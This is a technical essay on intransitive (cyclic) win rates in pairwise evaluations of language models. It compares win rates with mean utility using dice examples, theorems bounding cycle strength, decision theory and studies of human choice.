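The divisor s sets the amount of noise. When two outputs are one point apart, a rater picks the better one 73% of the time with s = 1 and 62% of the time with s = 2. The win rates for Q, R and S are as follows.

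| Contest | Rater without error | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q against R | 55.6% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| R against S | 55.6% | 53.0% | 51.3% |
| S against Q | 55.6% | 53.0% | 51.3% |

The cycle still exists at s = 1 but disappears once s exceeds about 1.09. At s = 2, R beats both Q and S, and S beats Q. Q loses its lead over R because two of its five winning pairs have a margin of only one point, and a noisy rater often gets those wrong. All four of R's winning pairs have margins of at least two points.

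The cycle of A, B and C disappears when the rater is less accurate. At s = 0.5, B beats A 53.3% of the time, C beats B 62.2% of the time and A beats C 53.6% of the time. At s = 1, the first two win rates fall to 50.4% and 54.8%, and A beats C 48.6% of the time. The models then rank C, B, A, in the order of their means.

Noise tends to make win rates follow the order of the models' mean utilities because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. When the noise scale s is large compared with the utility differences, the win rate is close to ½ plus the difference in means divided by 4s. As s grows, every win rate approaches 50%, so evaluators need many more comparisons to find out which model is ahead.

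Pomatto and colleagues prove a stronger result for a rater who perceives each output's utility with an independent random error. If X has a higher mean than Y, some distribution of errors makes the perceived utilities of X dominate those of Y. For any finite set of models with different means and finite moments, a single error distribution can put them all in the order of their means. The noise may have to be very large. In the paper's example, noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $10 dominate receiving nothing. Breaking a cycle takes much less noise, because the win rates only have to cross one half.

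Noise can break a cycle only if errors are more common for some pairs of outputs than for others. Suppose a rater flips a coin in half of all comparisons and judges perfectly in the rest. The win rates around the cycle of A, B and C fall from 58%, 70% and 60% to 54%, 60% and 55%. Random guessing at a fixed rate moves every win rate toward 50% by the same proportion, so it can hide a cycle in a small sample but never remove it.

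### Bradley–Terry between outputs but not between models

At s = 1, raters comparing outputs of Q, R and S follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each output's utility as its score. But the three models still form a cycle, so Bradley–Terry cannot describe the win rates between them. Each of these win rates is an average of many logistic probabilities, and such averages are generally not logistic functions of the differences between fixed model scores.

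The Bradley–Terry formula can give the wrong win rate between models even when there is no cycle. At s = 1, applying it to B's win rate over A and C's win rate over B gives C a 55.2% win rate over A, but the actual rate is 51.4%.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three outputs whose Bradley–Terry scores are 0, log 2 and log 9. One model always produces the middle output, and the other produces the worst with probability 2/3 and the best with probability 1/3. The second model has the higher average score, about 0.73 compared with 0.69, but the first wins 50 out of 99 comparisons on average.

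Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a way to avoid cycles when the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their method uses the choices to estimate the score difference between each pair of outputs, then averages those differences instead of the win probabilities. Like average margins, these averages cannot form a cycle.

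## How strong can a cycle be, and how often should one expect it?

In any cycle of three models on a single prompt, at least one win rate is 61.8% or lower, which corresponds to a lead of about 84 Elo points. Longer cycles can be stronger, but if the models draw their outputs independently, the lowest win rate in a cycle of any length stays below 75%.

### The strongest cycle of three

The three-model example already has the best possible structure for a strong cycle, and only its probabilities need adjusting. Suppose A gives its good answer with probability a instead of 0.6, and B gives its unhelpful answer with probability b instead of 0.7, while C stays the same.

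A then beats C with probability a, and C beats B with probability b. A beats B only when A's answer is good and B's is unhelpful, so B beats A with probability 1 − ab.

Raising a or b increases one win rate but lowers B's win rate over A. The lowest of the three win rates is as high as possible when all three are equal, so a = b = 1 − ab. Then a² + a = 1, which gives a = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

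Trybuła proved in 1961 that no other distributions do better. Demler and Demler explain that for any three models whose outputs never tie, some choice of a and b gives three win rates at least as high as the models' own. If the models' win rates were all above 0.618, then a, b and 1 − ab would be too. But when a and b are both above 0.618, 1 − ab is below it. Counting ties as half a win doesn't raise the limit, because adding a tiny random amount to every utility would turn each tie into an even chance and leave all other results unchanged.

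Trybuła's work also determines exactly which win rates can occur together. In the form used in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020), three win rates above one half can form a cycle exactly when the lowest plus the product of the other two is at most 1. For A, B and C, this sum is 0.58 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 1, so none of their win rates could be higher unless another were lower. For Q, R and S, the sum is 0.86. Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are all above one half 12.5% of the time, but they also satisfy the condition only 1.1% of the time.

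Cycles can also be extremely weak. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (Easlick, 2026) studies n-sided dice with faces between 1 and n. For every n from 9 up, three such dice form a cycle in which each win rate is the smallest above 50% that n-sided dice allow. With nine sides, each die beats the next in 41 of the 81 possible pairs of faces, or 50.6%. An evaluator would need about 26,000 comparisons per pair of dice for a lead this small to reach two standard errors.

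### Efron's dice and longer cycles

For four models the limit is 2/3, and Efron's dice reach it. These are the 0/4 die (two 0s and four 4s), the 3 die (all 3s), the 2/6 die (four 2s and two 6s), and the 1/5 die (three 1s and three 5s).

| Contest | How the first die wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0/4 against 3 | Rolls a 4 | 2/3 |
| 3 against 2/6 | Opponent rolls a 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/6 against 1/5 | Rolls a 6 (1/3), or a 2 against a 1 (1/3) | 2/3 |
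| 1/5 against 0/4 | Rolls a 5 (1/2), or a 1 against a 0 (1/6) | 2/3 |
| 2/6 against 0/4 | Rolls a 6 (1/3), or a 2 against a 0 (2/9) | 5/9 |
| 3 against 1/5 | Opponent rolls a 1 | 1/2 |

The other three dice still form a cycle without the 1/5 die. They have the same shapes as A, B and C, with a and b both equal to 2/3. The lowest win rate in this cycle is 5/9. Adding the 1/5 die replaces that 5/9 with two win rates of 2/3.

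The extra die helps because it makes the change from one die to the next more gradual. The 0/4 die rolls above 3 two thirds of the time, the 1/5 die half the time and the 2/6 die one third of the time. The 1/5 die loses to the 0/4 die only when it rolls low and the 0/4 die rolls high, which has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Similarly, the 2/6 die loses to the 1/5 die with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

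With more dice of this kind, the share of high rolls can fall in smaller steps from one die to the next, but it must still go from above one half to below it. At that crossing, one die rolls high at least half the time and the next rolls low at least half the time. The second die therefore loses to the first at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time, so its win rate against the first cannot exceed 3/4.

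The exact limit for a cycle of n models is

1 − 1/(4cos²(π/(n + 2))).

*Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* (Rooney, 2025) credits Trybuła with describing the limit implicitly in 1965, Bogdanov with finding this formula in 2010, and Komisarski with confirming it in 2021 by a geometric argument. Rooney proves that every rational number above 1/2 and up to the limit can be the common win rate in a cycle of n dice. Only cycles of four dice reach their limit exactly, because dice have rational win rates and the formula gives an irrational number for any other n. Models can reach the limit for any n, since their probabilities can be irrational.

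If no two models tie overall, any longer cycle includes three models that form a cycle themselves. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle. Otherwise W beats Y, and W, Y and Z form one. Even a group with a strong long cycle therefore includes at least one contest with a win rate of 61.8% or less.

### What two win rates imply about a third

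Trybuła also proved that the win rates around a cycle of any length multiply to at most 1/4. For three models, this follows from the condition above. If p is the product of the two higher win rates, the lowest is at most 1 − p, so the product of all three is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. For A, B and C, the product is 0.58 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 0.244.

This means that if X beats Y, Y beats Z, and the two win rates multiply to at least 1/2, Z cannot beat X. Two win rates of 71% are enough. Under Trybuła's condition, X must beat Z at least as often as the product of those two win rates. Win rates of 80% and 70%, for example, guarantee that X beats Z at least 56% of the time. In the three-model example, the highest product of two successive win rates is 0.42, which is too low to rule out the cycle.

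A cycle can include one lopsided result. If a is 0.51 and b is 0.98, A beats C 51% of the time, C beats B 98% of the time, and B still beats A 50.02% of the time.

### Looser limits on shared prompts

The limits so far apply to independent draws on one prompt. Win rates averaged over several prompts can exceed them. For example, the deterministic versions of Q, R and S have win rates of 2/3.

Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, considered the more general problem, in which the quantities can depend on each other in any way. Counting wins gives a limit for this case. If each of n models produces one output on the same prompt, and each output is compared with the next one around the cycle, at most n − 1 of the n comparisons can be wins, because with n wins utility would fall at every step and still return to its starting value. Ties don't raise this limit. If the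 outputs differ at all, at least one comparison is a loss, and if they are all equal, the n ties count as only n/2 wins.

Averaged over outputs and prompts, the n win rates in a cycle add up to at most n − 1, so the lowest is at most (n − 1)/n. Deterministic models reach this limit on n prompts if each prompt's ranking is the previous one with its top entry moved to the bottom.

| Models in the cycle | Limit on one prompt, independent draws | Limit over many prompts |
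|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 90% |

The rule for two successive wins is also weaker over many prompts. The three win rates in a cycle can then add up to as much as 2, so two of them rule out a closing win only if they add up to at least 1.5. Two wins at 75% are enough, but two at 72% are not, even though their product is above 1/2.

### How often random dice form cycles

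The frequency of cycles depends on where the models come from. Conrey and colleagues studied this with random n-sided dice whose faces are whole numbers from 1 to n and add up to n(n + 1)/2, the total on a standard die. There are 32 such dice with six sides, and in 4,417 ordered triples of them, the first die beats the second and the second beats the third. The first die then beats the third in 1,756 triples, loses to it in 1,731 and ties in 930.

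The researchers also sampled 10,000 triples of larger dice at each of several sizes. Cycles made up 19% of the triples with 10 sides and 24% with 50 sides. They conjectured that the share approaches 1/4 and that ties disappear as the number of sides grows. The share would also be 1/4 if fair coin flips decided the three contests, because two of the eight possible patterns of winners are cycles.

A short calculation shows why 1/4 is special. Pick a model at random from a large population without ties, and let s be the share of the population that it beats. Three models fail to form a cycle exactly when one of them beats both of the others, which has probability 3 · E[s²]. The mean of s is 1/2, so

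P(cycle) = 1/4 − 3 · Var(s).

Let s be the share of the other models that a given model beats. If the population has a strict ranking, s is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with variance 1/12, and the chance that a random triple is a cycle is zero. If every model beats exactly half of the others, the chance is 1/4, the highest possible value. If s is spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, 16% of triples are cycles.

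Polymath (2022), an open online collaboration, proved in *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* that almost every die beats about half of the others. It counted different orders of the same faces as different dice, which gives more weight to dice with many distinct numbers. Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *The intransitive dice kernel*, then proved the limit of 1/4 for the original dice.

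These cycles are common but weak. Cornacchia and Hązła (2020) note in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* that, for a closely related kind of dice, a typical win rate differs from one half by an amount of order 1/n.

### Why equal totals matter

Cycles become very rare if the dice's face totals can differ. Conrey and colleagues found only three cycles in a sample of 1,000 triples of 50-sided dice with no restriction on the total. *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* (Coelho, Franco and colleagues, 2023) proved that if all faces are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of faces grows.

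The reason is that a single number then determines the winner of almost every contest. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the distribution the faces are drawn from. A die's win rate against a fresh draw from this distribution is the average of F over its faces. This average typically differs between two random dice by about 1/√n. Other differences in their shapes change the win rate by only about 1/n, so the die with the higher average nearly always wins. As with a fixed opponent, ranking dice by one number cannot produce a cycle.

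If the faces come from a uniform distribution, F is a straight line, so dice with equal totals also have equal averages of F. Only small differences in shape then decide the contests, and the results can form cycles. The totals have to be very close for this to happen. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) reports that for faces drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the dice become transitive again once their totals can vary by much more than log n. Unrestricted totals typically vary by about √n.

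Hązła and colleagues prove that the chance of a cycle among dice with equal totals approaches zero when the faces have a non-uniform, continuous density on an interval and enough finite moments (twelve suffice). Such dice usually have different averages of F, and the die with the higher average wins. Consistent with this, Conrey and colleagues found only 13 cycles among 1,000 triples of 20-sided dice when they kept the total fixed but allowed faces above n.

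For language models, an equal total therefore corresponds to an equal win rate against the field's typical outputs. Equal mean utility matters only if it implies that equal win rate, as it does for Q, R and S.

### Larger groups and models of similar quality

Conrey and colleagues also conjectured that all patterns of winners are equally likely in larger groups of dice. Cornacchia and Hązła disproved a version of this for four n-sided dice whose faces are random real numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to n/2. For large n, the chance that the four dice form a strict ranking is higher than the 3/8 it would be if a coin flip decided each pair. Cycles through all four dice are also more common than with coin flips. Hązła told Quanta Magazine that if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the chance that D beats A is probably about 52%. This happens because two random dice can resemble each other and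 so tend to beat the same opponents.

The chance that one die beats all the others is still what it would be if a fair coin flip decided each pairing. Sah and Sawhney's results imply that for m dice this chance approaches m/2^(m−1), which is 50% for four dice and about 2% for ten.

The theorems concern shapes drawn at random from a specific collection. Developers do not choose output distributions that way, so these figures should not be read as forecasts for language models. The formula with Var(s) applies more generally, to any large population without ties. It implies that cycles are most common when all models beat about the same number of competitors. But models with similar win rates against the field can still have a strict ranking if small differences in one underlying quality decide every contest.

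Hązła and colleagues also study elections, which resemble comparisons of deterministic models over many prompts, where each prompt corresponds to a voter. If every voter ranks three candidates at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Among elections in which all three pairwise contests are nearly tied, the chance rises to 25%. With ten candidates, some candidate beats all the others about 51% of the time, but only 2% of the time when every pairwise contest is nearly tied.

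If some models are better than others, their rankings on real prompts are not random. A consistent advantage produces a lead that grows in proportion to the number of prompts, whereas random rankings produce leads that grow only with the square root of that number. On a large enough set of prompts, even a small consistent advantage therefore outweighs the chance differences that create cycles when rankings are random.

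## Is the model that wins more often the better model?

Even with only two models, the one that wins more often can have the lower mean utility. A, for example, usually beats C but has a lower mean. This can happen because win rates depend only on the order of the utilities, whereas means also depend on the distances between them.

Each row of the following table gives new utilities to the five answers about the wine stain without changing their ranking. The models still produce each answer as often as before.

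| Utilities of the five answers | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Order of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | C, B, A |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 | 2.8 | 16.4 | 3.0 | B, C, A |
| 1, 2, 3, 40, 41 | 24.4 | 13.7 | 3.0 | A, B, C |
| −100, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −37.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | C, B, A |
| 1.4, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.96 | 2.9 | 3.0 | C, A, B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4.9, 5 | 3.34 | 2.9 | 3.0 | A, C, B |
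| 1, 2, 3, 4.9, 50 | 3.34 | 16.4 | 3.0 | B, A, C |

The last column contains all six possible orders of the three models, which can happen only because no model dominates another. The three win rates around the cycle are the same in every row, so they do not determine which model has the highest mean.

If there are no ties, the difference between two means splits into a part from wins and a part from losses. Suppose X beats Y with probability W, wins by m₁ on average and loses by m₂ on average. Then

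E[u(x)] − E[u(y)] = W · m₁ − (1 − W) · m₂.

X has the higher mean exactly when m₂/m₁ is smaller than the win ratio, W/(1 − W). A's win ratio over C is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but A loses by 2 points and wins by 1, so m₂/m₁ is 2 and C has the higher mean.

On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, the average loss is at most four times the average win. A win rate of 80% therefore guarantees a mean at least as high as the opponent's. If the worst answer has utility −100 instead of 1, the guarantee requires a win rate above 99%.

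### Rare, very bad outputs

The difference matters most when a model is usually good but rarely dangerous. Suppose a model D gives the answer of utility 4 99.9% of the time and otherwise recommends a mixture of cleaning products that gives off poisonous gas. D beats C 99.9% of the time, however bad that advice is. D's mean is 3.996 + 0.001v, where v is the utility of the dangerous answer, so it is lower than C's mean when v is below −996. Fixing the fault completely would raise D's win rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

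Averaging utilities instead of counting wins doesn't make the fault easy to find. A sample of 1,000 answers from D contains no dangerous one 37% of the time, and the sample mean is then exactly 4. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticizes current safety evaluations for varying the inputs but ignoring the rare outputs that a model can produce for a single input. Its method steers a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, samples from this version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This estimates the original model's probability of producing a harmful answer from far fewer samples.

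*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly addresses rare prompts by estimating how often a severe response occurs under a stated distribution of prompts. The researchers found that these estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where they ran both, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

Calculating a mean also requires a weight for each kind of failure. *UtilityBench* (2026) weights a model's errors by their consequences and finds differences between models that accuracy misses. Models that solve problems better do not reliably behave more responsibly. But the paper acknowledges that neither the severity of an error nor the right penalty for refusing to answer is constant in real applications.

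### The argument for mean utility

If utilities were arbitrary labels, there would be no reason to average them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard reason in 1944, by deriving utilities from choices between gambles. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the same reasoning to a developer who chooses between language models. It uses four axioms:

- Completeness: the developer can compare any two models, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
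- Transitivity: a developer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the developer's preferences, some random mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: a developer who prefers X to Y still prefers X after mixing both with the same third model in the same proportion.

The developer's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility r(x, y) for each answer y to each prompt x such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher value of

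Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. This is the mean utility, with the importance of each prompt included in r.

The gambles also set the scale of utility. Suppose the developer assigns 1 to the bleach advice and 5 to the best answer. Another answer has utility 4 if the developer is indifferent between giving it for certain and taking a 75% chance of the best answer and a 25% chance of the bleach advice. The usual cleaning method has utility 3 if the developer would give it up for a chance at the best answer when the risk of the bleach advice is at most 50%. If the developer would accept a risk of at most 1.9%, the bleach advice has utility −100 instead of 1. The rows of the table above therefore describe developers with different attitudes to risk.

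Whitfill and Slocum prove that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding 10 to the utility of every answer to one prompt therefore leaves the preferences unchanged, but doubling the utilities on that prompt alone makes it count twice as much.

Always preferring the model with the higher win rate violates transitivity whenever there is a cycle, and it can also violate independence. Suppose a service randomly sends half its requests to A and half to C. B beats A 58% of the time, but replacing A with B would produce a service that beats the old one in only 44.5% of comparisons. That figure is the average of the win rates of B over A (58%), B over C (30%), C over A (40%), and C over a second copy of itself (50%).

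A common objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who holds them. Suppose a user of model A will pay one cent to switch for every percentage point by which the new model's win rate over the current one exceeds 50%. The user pays 8 cents to replace A with B, 20 cents to replace B with C, and 10 cents to replace C with A, and so ends up with A again but 38 cents poorer. A user who instead pays 10 cents for each 0.1 of mean utility would pay 10 cents for B and another 10 for C, but would require 20 cents to take A back, and so would lose nothing.

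This argument works only against someone who accepts each trade without looking ahead. A user who sees the whole sequence can refuse the first offer, but that means keeping A even though B wins more often, so the user no longer follows the win rate in every pairwise choice.

### The argument for the win rate

The case for win rates begins with the available data, which usually record only which of two answers a rater prefers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations such data can support without further assumptions. They require that, for a fixed prompt and pair of answers, a model's score rise with the probability that raters prefer its answer. The score must also weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. The only evaluations that meet both conditions are win rates against a chosen opponent, possibly with an increasing function h applied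 to each preference probability before averaging.

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and h is the logarithm of the odds, the result is the mean Bradley–Terry score minus a constant. Zhang and Ranganath note that real raters need not follow that model. If raters make no mistakes, every preference probability is 0, ½ or 1, so no choice of h can recover the distances between utilities.

Whitfill and Slocum agree that comparisons don't contain these distances but draw the opposite conclusion, that no method based on order alone can always find the preferred model. Suppose two developers agree that one model is better on the first of two prompts and another is better on the second, but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any method that uses only these data picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the one they don't prefer.

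How often raters choose the better answer is also a poor measure of how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign similar gaps to both pairs.

To solve this, the researchers ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. In one case the poorer response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", and the rater valued a complete answer at 6.34. A more formal answer about the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than an accurate but chattier one. In a test with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts favored the model that the rater preferred overall 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that utility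 is proportional to money. Still, the result suggests that people can report how much better one answer is than another accurately enough for the extra information to be useful.

Win rates also have the practical advantage of resisting outliers. If someone enters a score of 5 as 5,000 in a set of 1,000 scores, the mean rises by about 5 points, while the win rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But this resistance to outliers also hides D's dangerous answers.

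Some decisions depend only on which option wins. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who will reward a broker for choosing the portfolio that earns more over the coming year. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B always yields $3 million. Portfolio C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, but C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who inferred from the first two comparisons that A is the better choice against C would miss the reward more often than not.

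This broker can still be maximizing expected utility, if receiving the reward has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0. The cycle arises because the value of a $4 million return depends on which portfolio it has to beat. The broker's reasoning doesn't apply when an answer's utility is the same whatever the alternative, as it is for the models here.

Which model is likelier to win also depends on the number of requests. A usually beats C on a single request, but if a user adds up the utilities of 100 independent answers from each model, A's total is higher only about 9% of the time. Over enough requests, the difference in means outweighs chance, so the model with the higher mean is likelier to have the higher total, provided that utilities add up across requests.

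Demler and Demler report that medical statisticians disagree about whether the possibility of cycles is a flaw of the win ratio. They regard a cycle as evidence that no treatment is clearly best. Means and medians cannot reveal this, so Demler and Demler recommend publishing pairwise results alongside them.

### Decision rules that allow cycles

Other measures besides the win rate are also based on winning. In *Apple Pie Paradox*, W. H. Cherry works through an example from a November 1972 talk by the statistician Colin Blyth. A diner rates three kinds of pie from 1 to 6, and the quality of each varies independently.

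| Pie | Enjoyment | Mean | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Always 3 | 3.00 | 28.6% |
| Blueberry | 1 (probability 0.51) or 5 (0.49) | 2.96 | 38.2% |
| Cherry | 2 (0.56), 4 (0.22) or 6 (0.22) | 3.32 | 33.2% |

Apple beats blueberry 51% of the time and cherry 56% of the time, but blueberry is the most likely to be the best of the three, and cherry has the highest mean. A diner who always picks the option most likely to be best would order blueberry from the full menu but switch to apple if the restaurant ran out of cherry.

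Economists have studied the pairwise version of this rule as a theory of choice. In *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, Blavatskyy (2006) considers a person who prefers whichever of two gambles is more likely to give the better outcome. In an earlier working paper, Blavatskyy derives the rule from five axioms, which include completeness, continuity and respect for dominance, but not transitivity. As with graded answers, preferences can form a cycle only if there are at least four possible outcomes.

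The least familiar axiom concerns small probabilities. With three outcomes, a person who follows the most-probable-winner rule is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or worst. Under expected utility, a 1% chance of the middle outcome would then be as good as a 0.5% chance of the best, if the worst outcome happens otherwise in both cases. Under the most-probable-winner rule, the chance of the best outcome must be about 0.99% to be as good. When the worst outcome is nearly certain, a person who follows the rule values the best outcome almost no more than the middle one.

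Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, allows cycles for a different reason. It assumes that people compare what they received with what they would have received from the other choice. Applied to models, it prefers X to Y when

E[ψ(u(x), u(y))] > 0,

where ψ measures the advantage of getting the first outcome when the alternative would have given the second. If ψ is the difference in utility, the rule compares means. If ψ is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, it compares win rates. Regret theory assumes that large differences count more than proportionally, whereas a win rate ignores their size.

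In *Nontransitive Preferences*, Peter Fishburn describes an example in which the three rules give different results. In it, four options pay different amounts in four equally likely situations.

| Option | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
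| Fourth | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

The options are equally good under expected utility, because each offers the same four prizes with the same probabilities. Each option pays $1,000 more than the next in three situations and $3,000 less in the other, and the fourth option compares with the first in the same way. A person who counts wins therefore prefers them in a cycle. A person who fears the regret of losing $3,000 can prefer them in the opposite cycle.

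Fishburn's own theory includes all these rules. It represents preferences by a function φ(X, Y) that is positive when the person prefers X to Y. The function changes sign when X and Y are swapped, and it is linear in the probabilities of each. Both W(X, Y) − ½ and the difference between two means have these properties. The theory, called SSB after its skew-symmetric bilinear function, drops the transitivity and independence axioms but keeps continuity, convexity and monotonicity (*SSB utility theory*, 1984).

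A person with such preferences can avoid trading forever. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), the minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that some random mixture of the options is at least as good as every alternative. A person who holds this mixture has no reason to pay for a trade.

*Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) examines the version of the theory that adds up advantages over separate situations, as in Fishburn's example. If such preferences are transitive, they reduce to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which means maximizing a mean. Fishburn accepts cycles to keep the more general theory, and argues that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences.

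### Do people choose in cycles?

Butler and Pogrebna tested this with 100 students at the University of Warwick. They designed 11 sets of three lotteries, each lottery with three equally likely prizes. The students chose between every pair in a set, and later made all the choices again in a different order. Each student then played one randomly selected choice for real money.

The set that produced the most cycles had the same shape as models A, C and B. Lottery X paid £15, £15 or £3, lottery Y always paid £10, and lottery Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

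| Choice | More likely winner | Higher mean | What most students chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X (67%) | X (£11 against £10) | Y (71.5%) |
| Y or Z | Y (67%) | Z (£12.33 against £10) | Z (64.5%) |
| Z or X | Z (56%) | Z (£12.33 against £11) | X (73%) |

The majority choices form a cycle, but in the opposite direction to the win rates. For this set, 59% of the students' response patterns were cyclic. Across ten sets, excluding a control that produced 6%, the average was 26.5%. About 19 percentage points of that were in the opposite direction to the win rates, and 7 were in the same direction.

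An average of 26.5% is weak evidence by itself, because students who flipped a coin for every choice would produce cycles 25% of the time. The repeated choices are more informative. In 366 cases a student gave the same three answers both times, and in 117 of those cases the answers formed a cycle.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) used the repetitions to estimate how often students made mistakes and so separate errors from real preferences. About 18% of preferences were cycles in the reverse direction, the direction regret theory predicts. The evidence was convincing for three of the 11 sets. In the set shown above, 26 students gave the reverse cycle both times, and nobody gave the win-rate cycle both times. Birnbaum rejects the most-probable-winner rule as a description of how people choose.

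Birnbaum (2021) used the same type of lotteries in a follow-up, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, and presented each choice 60 times to 22 people. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, but most people's choices were consistent with transitivity.

Since Butler and Pogrebna designed the lotteries to produce cycles, these figures don't indicate how common cycles are in ordinary decisions. They do count against defending win rates by saying that people naturally prefer the likelier winner. However, the students chose between whole lotteries, while someone who rates language models usually sees only one output from each.

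### What each measure assumes

Choosing a model by mean utility requires that differences in utility between answers be meaningful and use the same unit on every prompt. The developer must also accept the independence axiom and have a credible estimate of how often very bad answers occur and how bad they are.

Choosing a model by win rate requires only the order of the answers on each prompt, but it makes a stronger assumption about the decision, which is that only beating a particular opponent matters. A narrow win must then be worth as much as a wide one, and every comparison must have the same stakes. This suits the broker who earns a fixed reward for beating a rival, but not a medical assistant whose worst answers can injure patients.

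A developer without a full utility scale can still work out how large the losses would have to be, relative to the gains, to reverse a result. A's win ratio over C is 1.5, so A is the better choice on average only if the harm from giving the bleach advice instead of the usual method is less than 1.5 times the benefit of adding the warning.

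## Do real comparisons of language models show cycles, and what causes them?

Real comparisons of language models do show cycles. Most published cycles are weak enough to be due to chance, or come from inconsistent automatic judges. None of the studies discussed here isolates a cycle caused by output spread alone, like the one models A, B and C form.

### Four explanations for the same win rates

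You can't tell from a table of win rates what caused a cycle in it. So far, the cycle of A, B and C, with win rates of 58%, 70% and 60%, has come from variation in the models' outputs, with every rater using the same utility. Variation between prompts can also cause a cycle, as it does with the deterministic versions of Q, R and S.

Raters who disagree can produce the same numbers. Suppose each model always gives the same answer, and 42% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, 28% rank them C, B, A, 18% rank them B, A, C, and 12% rank them B, C, A. Each rater is consistent, but majorities prefer A to C, C to B, and B to A, which is a cycle as in Condorcet's paradox.

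A single judge could also produce these win rates on three answers that never change, by preferring B's answer to A's 58% of the time, and so on for the other pairs. Ordinary mistakes don't cause this, because if a judge is more likely to choose an answer the better it is, the better of two fixed answers wins more than half the time. To form a cycle, the judge must treat different pairs differently, for example by weighing accuracy in one comparison and tone in another. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first also produces a cycle if the evaluator always shows A before C, C before B and B before A.

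Finally, the cycle may be due to sampling error. If three models are equally good and the evaluator makes fresh comparisons for each pair, about a quarter of all samples show a cycle. Larger samples bring the win rates in these cycles closer to 50% but don't make the cycles less common. If the models differ in quality, larger samples do make false cycles rarer. Suppose X beats Y 52% of the time, Y beats Z 52% of the time and X beats Z 54% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, about 18% of samples show a cycle. With 2,500 per pair, only about 0.05% do.

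### How to tell them apart

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Resample the data or collect more | The cycle often disappears |
| An inconsistent judge | Take one answer from each model and have the judge compare all three pairs repeatedly, in both orders | The judge's preferences among the same answers form a cycle |
| Raters with different utilities | Have each rater compare all three pairs of the same answers | Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle |
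| Spread across prompts | Calculate win rates separately for each prompt | The cycle appears only after averaging over prompts |
| Spread of outputs | Draw many answers from each model to one prompt and have one consistent rater rank them all | The ranking has no contradictions, but the win rates form a cycle |

Resampling means drawing a new data set at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every win rate. In one example from *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models play Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. The full results contain no cycles, and resamples contain 0.047 cycles on average. When the researchers cut each resample to 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048. Votes are not independent if many come from the same person or concern the same prompt, so the evaluator should then resample by person or by prompt, keeping each group of votes together.

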